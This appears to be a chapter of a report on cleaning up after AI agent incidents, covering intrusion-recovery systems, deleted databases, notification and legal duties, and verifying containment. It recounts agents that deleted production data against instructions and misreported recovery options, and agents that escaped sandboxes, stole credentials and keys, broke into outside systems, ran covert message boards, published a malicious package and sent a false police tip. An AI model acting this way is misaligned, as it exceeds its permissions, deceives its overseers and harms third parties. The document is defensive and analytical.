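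Retro added 35% to the processing time of a website for submitting conference papers and produced about 4 gigabytes of logs a day. For the most demanding workloads, it added 89–127% and produced 100–150 gigabytes of logs a day. Using a second processor core removed most of the slowdown.

Retro also assumes that the attacker has not altered the core of the operating system, the checkpoints or the logs. That is a risky assumption if an agent had administrator access.

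### Warp and web applications

Retro works less well for a shop whose prices are in a database, because it sees the database as a file. To undo the price cut, it would restore the whole file and repeat every query since. Warp, which Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*, can restore individual rows. It keeps every version of each row and the period in which that version was current:

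| Price | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Before 08:00 | 09:00 |
| 80 | 09:00 | 11:00 |
| 90 | 11:00 | Now |

To undo the cut, Warp would return this row to 100 and look for later requests that read or changed it. The customer's order read the price and the clerk's edit changed it, so Warp would run both again, and the edit would leave the price at 90. Warp could skip orders for other products if it could tell from their queries that they had not used this row.

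The rerun gives a total of 300 for the order, but the customer paid 240 and might not have bought anything at the higher price. The shop should use the rerun to calculate the difference, (100 − 80) × 3 = 60, and flag it for a person to deal with rather than change the customer's bill automatically.

Warp can also repeat what people did in their browsers, if they have installed an extension that records it. It opens the repaired page in a browser on the server and repeats the user's typing and clicks. If this is impossible, for example because the user edited a page that the attacker had created, then the next time the user logs in, Warp asks them what to do.

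An administrator can use Warp without finding the attack first. When developers fix a security flaw, Warp can rerun past requests on the corrected code, and any request that behaves differently may have exploited the flaw. This doesn't work for an agent that used a stolen password, because its requests look the same as the owner's. In that case, responders have to tell Warp which requests to undo, and an inventory of the agent's actions would help them identify those requests.

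Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with 100 simulated users in each of six scenarios. Warp repaired all six, and only four users in total had to resolve a conflict. The time it needed varied enormously:

| Scenario | Page visits repeated | Original processing time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator gives a user access by mistake | 13 of 1,000 | 177 seconds | 11 seconds |
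| Malicious script affects users near the end of the test | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| The same script affects users near the start | 14 of 1,011 | 178 seconds | 67 seconds |
| A hidden page tricks users into editing the wiki | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 seconds | 1,752 seconds |

The mistaken access probably most resembles a change made by an agent, and Warp undid it quickly. The two script attacks show that a problem found late takes more work to repair. Warp repeated the same number of page visits in both, but it checked or repeated about seven times as many database queries when the attack came early. In the last scenario, the security fix affected every page visit, and the repair took ten times as long as the original work.

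The site can stay online during a repair because Warp works on a separate version of the data and switches to it at the end. In normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24–27% and stored 2–3.2 gigabytes a day.

### Aire and repair across services

A change may also have spread to someone else's systems. Suppose the shop automatically sends each new price to a comparison website. Correcting the shop's database would leave the price of 80 in the website's price history.

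*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which extends Warp's approach to this situation. Each service repairs its own data and then sends other services corrections to its earlier messages. A correction can replace or delete an earlier request, add a missing one, or revise a response the service gave to someone else's request. In the example, the shop would send the comparison website a request to delete the 09:00 update. The website would undo the update's effects and send out any corrections of its own.

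The repair system has no central coordinator, because companies have little reason to let an outsider rewrite their data. Each service decides which repair requests to accept, since otherwise an attacker could use the system to change old records. If a service is offline, its corrections wait until it returns, and the other services continue.

Services can therefore disagree for a while. Aire's design calls for developers to make each repair look like an ordinary change by another user, since most online services already have to handle several people changing the same data.

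In the main test, an administrator's mistaken setting let an attacker join a question-and-answer forum under someone else's identity and post code, which the forum automatically copied to a code-sharing site. When the administrator cancelled the setting, Aire removed the false account, the post and the copied code. On the forum, it repeated 105 of 2,196 requests in 84 seconds, while all the original work had taken 178 seconds. Aire increased processor use by 19–30% in normal operation.

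Chandra and colleagues also tried a repair after the necessary access tokens had expired. The receiving service rejected the corrections until the user supplied a new token. The same problem could easily arise after an agent incident, because responders may revoke the agent's token before they start reversing its changes. They would then need another way to prove that they are allowed to correct the old requests.

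Retro, Warp and Aire were research prototypes. All three need to be running before the incident, and Aire must be running on every affected service. Most responders will have to approximate selective undo by hand. They can load an old snapshot on a separate machine, add the legitimate changes from the application's own records, and compare the result with the live data.

### Limits of undo

Even perfect records can't show what people would have done without the agent. Suppose an agent cuts a price from 100 to 80, and a clerk then changes it to 90. The clerk may have done so only because 80 looked too low, and might have left a price of 100 alone. Selective undo, which removes the agent's change but keeps later ones, would leave the price at 90 because the clerk entered a fixed value. If the clerk had instead clicked a button that raised the price by 10, replaying that click from 100 would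 produce 110, which nobody intended. Someone should review later decisions that may have depended on the agent's change. The longer the change goes unnoticed, the more of these decisions there will be.

Software also can't take back what it has already sent. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro emails the user a list of the differences. For other network traffic, it prompts the administrator to ignore the difference, send the corrected data, or handle it manually. Warp can't reverse the theft of private information, though it can help identify the people affected.

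Retro can undo only changes still in its logs. Anthropic found its January incident only after about seven months. Keeping Retro's logs that long would take about 840 gigabytes at 4 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary disk, but more than 31 terabytes at 150 gigabytes a day.

Some services don't give customers a way to restore earlier data. In 2013, Chandra and colleagues examined the programming interfaces of ten popular online services. All ten let programs create, change and delete data, but only five, including Dropbox and GitHub, let them retrieve earlier versions. Facebook, Twitter and Salesforce were among the five that didn't. Some of these services have probably changed since then, but the problem remains wherever a service provides only the latest version. Responders then need their own record of the earlier data, or they have to ask whether the provider has a backup that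 customers can't see.

### Recovering deleted databases

The best-known recoveries from an agent's mistakes involve coding agents that deleted live databases. Users had given these agents access to real systems, so the agents did not escape from a sandbox, but the owners faced the same problem of recovering the data.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

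The agent had no special knowledge of what Replit had kept, so its statement was weak evidence. Responders should check the provider's restore tools and contact its support staff before rebuilding anything. They should also stop programs from writing to the affected storage, because new data can overwrite deleted data that might still be recoverable.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It also deleted the backups attached to the same storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Rental companies relied on PocketOS for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and some could not operate without it. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

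An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, removing months of customer data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway's programming interface deleted the backups along with the database. Backups offer little protection against an agent if the command that deletes the original data can also delete them.

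Crane's account covers the first 30 hours, when the data was still missing. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, reportedly by rebuilding it from earlier backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and reports that Railway extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions. PocketOS was fortunate that Railway could recover the data, because PocketOS could not have restored it from the backups it controlled.

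Deleting a database does more immediate damage than cutting one price, but it can be simpler to reverse. The owner usually notices at once, and people can do little new work while the service is down, so restoring a recent snapshot loses little. A changed price may go unnoticed for months while customers place orders and clerks make edits. By then, a snapshot from before the change may be almost useless, because restoring it would erase those orders and edits.

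## Effects on other organisations and on people

Railway could restore PocketOS's database because the data was on Railway's own servers and belonged to its customer. But an operator whose agent has changed a stranger's system needs permission to undo the change, even if the transcript shows exactly which file to delete.

### Permission to clean up

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and creates an administrator account. The password is in the transcript, so the operator could log in and delete the account within a minute, but that would be a second unauthorised access. Broadly, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit deliberate access to a computer without permission, and neither has a general exception for people who mean to help. The second access might be harder to defend than the first, because the operator can say it never meant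 its agent to reach the server, while an employee who logs in to delete the account is clearly doing so deliberately.

Deleting the account could also destroy evidence of when the agent created it and what the agent did with it. The employee's login would add new entries to the logs, which the owner would have to separate from the agent's. The owner needs those logs to work out which data the agent saw, whom to tell, and whether anyone else got in the same way.

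The best argument for acting without the system owner's permission is speed, since a planted script can do a lot of damage while the owner is asleep. But an operator can often stop the agent, close any tunnels to its own machines, and shut down servers it controls without entering anyone else's system. An account that the agent registered under an invented name is less clear-cut. Closing it doesn't intrude on another customer, but it may erase posts and messages that the service wants to examine, so the operator should still contact the service first.

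Usually, the operator should notify the owner, who can clean up or give the operator written permission for specific tasks. If the owner doesn't reply, or the artifact is on a public platform, the operator can ask the host or registry to act. PyPI (2025) describes such a cleanup after attackers stole a developer's login. The attackers' two access tokens were revoked, the two releases they had uploaded were removed, and the website they had used to steal the login was taken down.

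Sometimes the two sides need to work together. OpenAI worked with JFrog, whose software ran OpenAI's package server, to reproduce the flaws the agents had found and check that the patches worked.

As a last resort, a private company can ask a court for a civil order, though it can't obtain a search warrant. Since 2010, Microsoft has used US court orders to take control of internet domains that criminals used to command infected computers. This cuts the criminals off without anyone having to access the infected computers.

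### Two FBI operations

The US government has removed malicious software from computers without first asking their owners. In early 2021, intruders broke into many organisations' Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them run commands over the internet. Many owners removed the scripts after public warnings, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them weeks later.

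In April, a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove one group's remaining web shells. The FBI connected to each one, copied it as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it. The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious software. It tried to notify the servers' owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

The second operation dealt with PlugX, malicious software that the US Justice Department linked to hackers working for the Chinese government. French police and Sekoia, a French security company, had found that they could remove it from infected computers by sending a deletion command built into PlugX. The FBI tested the command to check that it didn't affect anything else on a computer. The FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants between August 2024 and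 January 2025.

Critics objected to the legal basis for such operations well before the first one. A 2016 change to the rules for federal warrants allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the change. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block it, arguing that one warrant could cover a huge number of computers, most of them belonging to victims of the crime.

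Remote cleanup also raises practical objections, since a command can damage a system that the sender knows little about. The 2021 operation left the servers open to the same attack, and an owner who heard that the FBI had removed the script might have assumed that the problem was solved. Sekoia had similar concerns about PlugX, which spreads on USB drives. The simple deletion command cleans the computer but not the drive, and cleaning both would mean tampering with people's files. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities.

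The case for both operations is that owners had been warned or were unlikely to notice the software, and that the intruders could have used it at any time. That seems reasonable for a narrow operation that a judge has approved, but it gives an AI company no authority to do the same. For anyone who has permission, the FBI's method is a good model of copying the artifact first, deleting only what has been identified, testing the deletion beforehand, and telling the owner what remains.

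### What to put in a notice

A useful notice lets the owner start work without having to ask the operator anything. Here is an invented example for an online shop:

> On 14 July, between 02:10 and 03:45 UTC, an AI agent we were testing logged in to your shop's administration page with the key ending in 7f2a. It changed the price of item 1182 from 100 to 80, created a user called "svc-sync", and downloaded about 300 customer records. We stopped the agent at 03:45. We hold one encrypted copy of the records. We have not logged in to your system, so we don't know whether the new user still works. The agent may also have read the other keys on that page. Please save your logs for 13 to 15 July before deleting anything. To check that this message is genuine, you can call the number on our website.

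The owner can use the times and time zone to find the right place in its logs, and the old price to reverse the change. The sentence about the other keys lets the owner replace those too. The operator should also list the network addresses the agent used, and the names and fingerprints of any files it left.

The last line of the notice is there because a message from a stranger who admits to breaking in and asks for a reply looks like a scam, and the recipient may delete it. The operator should give the owner a way to verify the message without relying on anything in it. If nobody answers, the operator can try the company's hosting provider or the national computer emergency response team, a public body that passes on such warnings.

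An operator shouldn't wait until it knows everything before notifying the owner of an affected system. On the first day, it can list the times, the stolen credentials and the known artifacts, then add to the list later. A first notice with only an apology and a promise of more information isn't much use, since the owner can't revoke a credential without knowing which one it is.

### How quickly operators gave notice

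The 2026 disclosures include enough dates for a rough comparison. Unlike the others, the last case in the table involved no break-in. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip through a public web form.

| Incident | Operator found it | Notice to those affected | Publication by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
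| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July | 30 July |
| January intrusion (Anthropic) | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI gave notice the same day partly because it was already in contact with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI had written as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to rotate the credentials in the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already rotated. The companies then found that Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, as well as the outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced.

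Neither company could have made this connection as quickly alone, so a notice with specific details can help the sender as well as the recipient.

The storage account belonged to a customer of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved and removed the agents' public files there, and found no evidence that they had affected the service beyond that account. Such a case affects at least the customer and the service, and the operator should notify both. The same applied to Modal and the customer whose sandbox the agents had used. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised, but the customer was still affected.

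Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday. When it published its post on 30 July, it was working with two of the organisations on the cleanup and still trying to reach the third. By 9 September, it had notified everyone affected, including those in the January case. The weekend's delay was short compared with the months since the earliest incident, but it carried some risk because the agent had stolen working credentials.

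Anthropic was slower with the police tip, taking nine days. The tip gave nobody access to anything, so the delay probably did less harm than a similar delay after an intrusion. Still, an operator needs very little investigation to tell the police that a message is false.

### The PyPI package

The package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI affected the registry itself, 15 outside systems and a security company's database. PyPI could clean up only its own part of this.

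The model spent most of its run getting a PyPI account. About three quarters of the way through its 1,881 actions, it published a malicious package that it expected its fictional target to install. It uploaded three versions. Real machines soon installed the package, and 15 of them ran its code. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code.

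At one of these companies, the scanner leaked its own credentials to the package, which sent them to a collection point that the model had set up. The model used the credentials to get into the company's live database. It later started preparing another malicious package, but the session timed out before it finished.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic's July post says the package was online for "roughly one hour", while its September assessment says PyPI removed it "within an hour". Both are true if it was online for slightly less than 60 minutes. A small difference could also arise because the package had three versions, and the time is longer when measured from the first upload than from the last. An organisation searching its records for the package should allow for the longer time and add a margin, because checking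 an extra hour of logs takes little effort.

New victims could install the package only during that hour, but the damage could last longer. The model still had the stolen credentials and whatever it had read from the database, and any company that had saved a copy of the package still had it. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff technical indicators to help them look for related uploads.

A malicious package can do far more damage in an hour online if it is popular. PyPI (2026) describes an attack in which people published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to AI models. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and 40–50% of those automatically fetch the latest version. At that rate, a malicious release would be installed about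 41,000 to 51,000 times in an hour (1,700 × 60 × 0.4 or 0.5). Mythos 5's package had no existing users, which is probably the main reason only scanners ran it.

Quarantine stops people from installing a package but does not delete it, so the registry's staff can still examine it, or restore it if the report was wrong. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and their reports can trigger a quarantine automatically. PyPI says it handled a later attack on another package, telnyx, this way. An operator that finds its agent's package still online should report it to the registry straight away, before finishing reading the transcript.

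### Effects that can only be corrected

When an agent has copied data, the operator can tell the owner exactly what it holds and who has seen it. Copies may be in the agent's sandbox, transcripts, backups and the files of outside investigators. The owner will usually want them all destroyed, but the operator may have to keep some if there is a lawsuit. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face intrusion has already led to one against OpenAI. An operator that has to keep copies can store them securely, restrict who can open them, and tell the owner when it expects to delete them.

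Publishing a transcript can spread the data further. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run, but held back the others to protect the organisations involved. That makes outside checking harder, but it seems right to put the victims' privacy first until they have finished replacing credentials and fixing flaws.

People whom an agent misled need a correction where they read the false statement. In AISI's case, deleting the agent's invented accounts hides their comments from new readers but doesn't inform anyone who has already read them, so the correction belongs in the same public discussion. The project's maintainers also need to know which emails came from the agent, so they don't have to guess whether other strangers who wrote to them were real.

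The false police tip is a small example of how an agent can mislead people without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended action, including a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

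One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The message went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic also told the police it planned to publish an account that Friday. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met company representatives. In a statement, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip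 for the first 72 of the 81 days, so faster notice would have helped much less than better monitoring.

The correction was easy because nobody had acted on the tip. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have questioned someone or spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. A correction would then have to go into the case file and reach everyone who had used the tip, possibly including lawyers. Deleting the tip would be a mistake, since the file would no longer show why the police had followed it.

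Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four intrusions. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. In some cases, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Where there was a fee, the operator could offer to pay it, which is about as close to a full remedy as is possible once data has been copied.

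### Reporting duties

The notices described so far are good practice. Several laws also require reports, but they differ in which organisations must report and which events they cover.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to its data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
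| California's data-breach law | The business that owns or licenses the data, to affected residents | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days after discovery, with some exceptions |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
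| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the GDPR, the company whose data the agent copied usually has to report the breach to the regulator. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company also has to tell them without undue delay. It may learn of the breach only from the operator, and that notice can start the 72-hour deadline for reporting to the regulator. If an operator writes on Monday at 09:00 to say that its agent may have accessed some data, the company may have until Thursday at 09:00 to report what kind of data was involved and roughly how many people it concerned. If the notice leaves out these details, the company has to spend those three days finding out what the operator already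 knows. The GDPR does allow it to report in stages. The operator may also have duties once it holds the data, though how the law treats an accidental copy is open to argument.

The EU AI Act applies more directly to the operator. Its code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear how this applies to testing, because the Act generally excludes research on models not yet on the market. OpenAI's main research model was never released, so a lawyer could argue that the Act did not cover it. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model, even though the agents ran a version with fewer safeguards.

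Breaking into a company and copying its code would not necessarily count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The closest match to the July intrusions is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

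From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Federal measures have so far been weaker. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic's October disclosure. In September, the heads of the leading companies had signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

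None of the deadlines in the table would clearly have applied to the police tip. The model stole no data and injured nobody, so Anthropic could probably have said nothing without breaking these rules. A new rule might therefore require notifying the owner of any outside system that an agent changed or deceived, whatever the severity. But agents make a great many harmless requests to websites, and owners would soon ignore notices about those.

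The Next Web points to a more basic weakness in these duties. Each starts only when a company knows about the incident, so a company that never searches its transcripts will have nothing to report. What staff noticed at the time therefore matters. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress ask again whether anyone at the company or its evaluation partner, Irregular, saw unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. They write that Anthropic's first response did not address the question.

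### The sites OpenAI had not disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the effects of its agents' actions in stages. It announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July and had added four other public services to the list by the end of the month (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). It published its full technical report on 26 August. In early September, outside researchers said the list was still incomplete.

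Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reports that the researchers first described a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over to exchange messages and cheat on tests. Within a week, the researchers had identified at least ten more sites the agents had used. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (2026) puts the number at 12 or more and describes most of the sites as obscure.

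OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its agents' activity and had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face incident, according to Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026). OpenAI could reasonably argue that posting on a wiki anyone can edit is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers, and that a technical report about one intrusion need not list every website an agent used. An operator also needs time to check outside claims, because warning a site's owner about messages that came from someone else could worry them for nothing.

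OpenAI's reply about how serious the activity was doesn't address the researchers' complaint about disclosure, and both could be right. Perhaps no other site suffered anything like the Hugging Face intrusion, but the person who runs a small wiki still has pages of agents' messages to delete, and may not know where they came from. Such sites often depend on volunteers, who are less able than a large company to investigate by themselves. OpenAI may have told some owners privately, which a public list of sites wouldn't show.

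Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that a later investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 sites, including the FBI's crime data explorer, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data was public, so these sites don't belong on the list of message boards, and the figure doesn't mean there were 55 break-ins. But Asymmetric also found attempts to create accounts, find exposed configuration files and erase records, which could leave effects that a site's owner would need to know about.

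The company studied activity from March until 20 September, two months after OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym runs. If any of the later activity came from OpenAI's agents, shutting down that evaluation did not stop all of it. Outside researchers can work only from what the agents left in public, while OpenAI has transcripts that could confirm or rule out many of these sites. The site owners' logs would also help, but many websites delete them after a few weeks, so an owner who hears about the activity in September may have no record of what happened in March.

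## Checking that the cleanup is complete

After an operator revokes credentials, removes artifacts and notifies the owners it knows about, it still has to find out what it missed. OpenAI cleaned up its package server twice in July 2026. Within two days of the first cleanup, agents were using the server to reach the internet again.

### The first cleanup

On 5 July, responders took the compromised server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also removed a shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached a public bug-tracking site at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by 16:01 that day.

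The cleanup removed the accounts, plugins and old messages that the agents had left on the server, and OpenAI reports no further use of the blocked route. On 9 July, agents obtained one-year tokens from the new server but failed to use them to gain administrator access. They regained that access only on 13 July, through a different flaw.

However, responders had set out to fix an administrator compromise, and agents didn't need administrator access to exchange messages or reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes losing the old message board as a side effect of the rebuild. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a board and some unauthorised internet access, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know how significant this was. They therefore had little reason to check whether agents could start another board.

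At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but this doesn't prove that outside access was blocked. OpenAI doesn't say who made the attempts. The server returned error code 400, which usually means that a request is badly formed, so a correctly formed one might have worked.

### The stolen signing key

At 08:46 on 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. Half an hour later, they used a forged token to look through eight administrator-only parts of the server. They also left the encrypted key in a readable part of the cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found all of this and became administrators again.

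This key was stolen a week after the first cleanup, so that cleanup did not miss it. OpenAI needed another cleanup between 13 and 19 July, but no alert prompted one until 12:03 on 19 July, more than six days after the theft. Replacing the key during that time would have made the cached copy useless. Deleting that copy would not have been enough, because agents had also sent the key to an outside site. A search for planted accounts might have found nothing, because agents that can make a new administrator token at any time don't need to leave an account behind.

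Agents returned on 8 July by exploiting a vulnerability in the server's software, and on 19 July by using something earlier agents had left behind. Better cleaning would have prevented only the second return. Responders who confuse the two may rebuild a clean server that needs a patch, or patch a server while a stolen key still works.

The distinction isn't always clear. OpenAI calls the flaw behind the July internet access separate and previously unknown, but agents had been using the same server to reach the internet since May. Patching each flaw still left the server with an internet connection that agents could try to misuse. Better cleanup also would not have prevented every incident on 19 July. In another run that day, agents exploited a recently published Linux flaw to take control of a machine underneath the package server, an attack that didn't depend on the stolen key.

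### The second cleanup

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents were using for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI's timeline of key events mentions only one administrator account created after the first rebuild, which an agent made at 16:48 on 19 July and responders deleted about eight hours later. The timeline doesn't claim to be complete, but anyone using it as a checklist would have missed at least 21 accounts.

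Alongside the full rebuild that followed, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access for research workloads, required each workload to run in a small virtual machine, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Removing the package server from that environment also removed the place where agents had been leaving messages.

| Step | What it removed | What remained or returned | What would have shown the gap |
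|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July: server offline, credentials revoked | Agents' access to the compromised server | The weaknesses that allowed messages and internet access | Asking the team that saw both in May |
| 6 July: rebuilt server | Old accounts, plugins and messages; a known route to administrator access | Other ways to post messages and reach the internet | A supervised agent trying to do both before evaluations resumed |
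| 13–19 July: no cleanup | Nothing | A working signing key in a readable cache | An alert for administrator tokens that the server had not issued; a search of the cache with an ordinary agent's permissions |
| Early 20 July: targeted removal | 6 pods and 22 accounts; use of 311 repositories | Anything responders had not identified | Comparison with a known-good baseline |
| From 20 July: full rebuild | Known and unknown leftovers on the rebuilt systems | Copies held elsewhere, and any flaws in the new configuration | Confirmation from outside owners; repeated attempts to break containment |

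### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a check that a system must pass before people start using it again. Responders should choose the tests before they finish cleaning, because afterwards it is tempting to choose tests the system already passes.

Old credentials should fail everywhere they used to work. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, so testing them all could take a long time. To check a stolen signing key, the tester should use it to sign a new token and confirm that every service rejects that token. Trying an old token isn't enough, since it may fail only because it has expired.

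Those 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. There is no public evidence that agents used them to interfere with monitoring. But responders should replace such credentials early, since otherwise they can't rely on a lack of alerts to rule out intruders.

A search should also find no known indicators, such as the names of planted accounts and files. Responders need to test the search, which they can do by placing a harmless file with a distinctive name in each kind of location and seeing whether the search finds it. If it misses a test file in the cache, its failure to find a stolen key there is little evidence that the key is gone.

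An agent's action can keep having effects after whatever it created is gone or inactive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack. It got around its sandbox and submitted the results to a public GitHub contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A search for the model's open submissions would find nothing, even though other people were now using its method.

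A rebuilt system's files, permissions and network settings should match its baseline. Comparing them shows whether anyone has added or changed something, but not whether the baseline was safe. OpenAI's rebuilt server would probably have passed this test on 6 July, because the agents' accounts and messages were gone. The later trouble came from what the new server allowed.

Responders can't run these tests on systems they don't own, so they have to ask the owners to confirm the removal. In an update to its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts on four outside services that agents accessed during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Those two may contain nothing to delete, but their owners still need to replace the exposed credentials. If an owner doesn't reply, the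 operator should record the item as unconfirmed and keep trying.

The last test is to give the original task to an agent with no memory of earlier runs and only the permissions an ordinary agent would have, and see whether it finds anything to reuse. OpenAI effectively ran this test by accident on 19 July, when a different model found the signing key. In a deliberate test, a person would supervise the agent and block its access to the internet.

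Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a similar procedure to organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards. Before an evaluation, the model inspects the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should be run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic designed this procedure to find ways out, but responders could also ask the agent to look for notes, accounts and readable keys. They should also rerun the original task with its original prompt, because an agent stuck on a difficult problem may search places that an agent asked to inspect the system would ignore.

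If one agent searches for leftovers and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the cleanup is complete. Responders can estimate how often agents find leftovers by hiding a harmless decoy key and counting how many agents find it. If each agent has a 40% chance of finding the key, one agent would miss it 60% of the time, but six agents working separately would all miss it about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). A real leftover may be harder to find than the decoy, so responders would probably need at least six agents to get the miss rate that low.

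Replaying an earlier failure has a similar weakness. OpenAI tested new safeguards on a small set of situations where its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But it warns that replays may not produce the same behaviour each time, because models act partly at random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore not have tested the safeguard.

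### What a quiet period proves

OpenAI's timeline shows no security alerts between 5 and 19 July, after the first cleanup. Agents were reaching the internet for more than eleven of those days and spent part of that time attacking Hugging Face. A period without alerts is evidence that a cleanup worked only if the operator's monitoring would have detected a recurrence.

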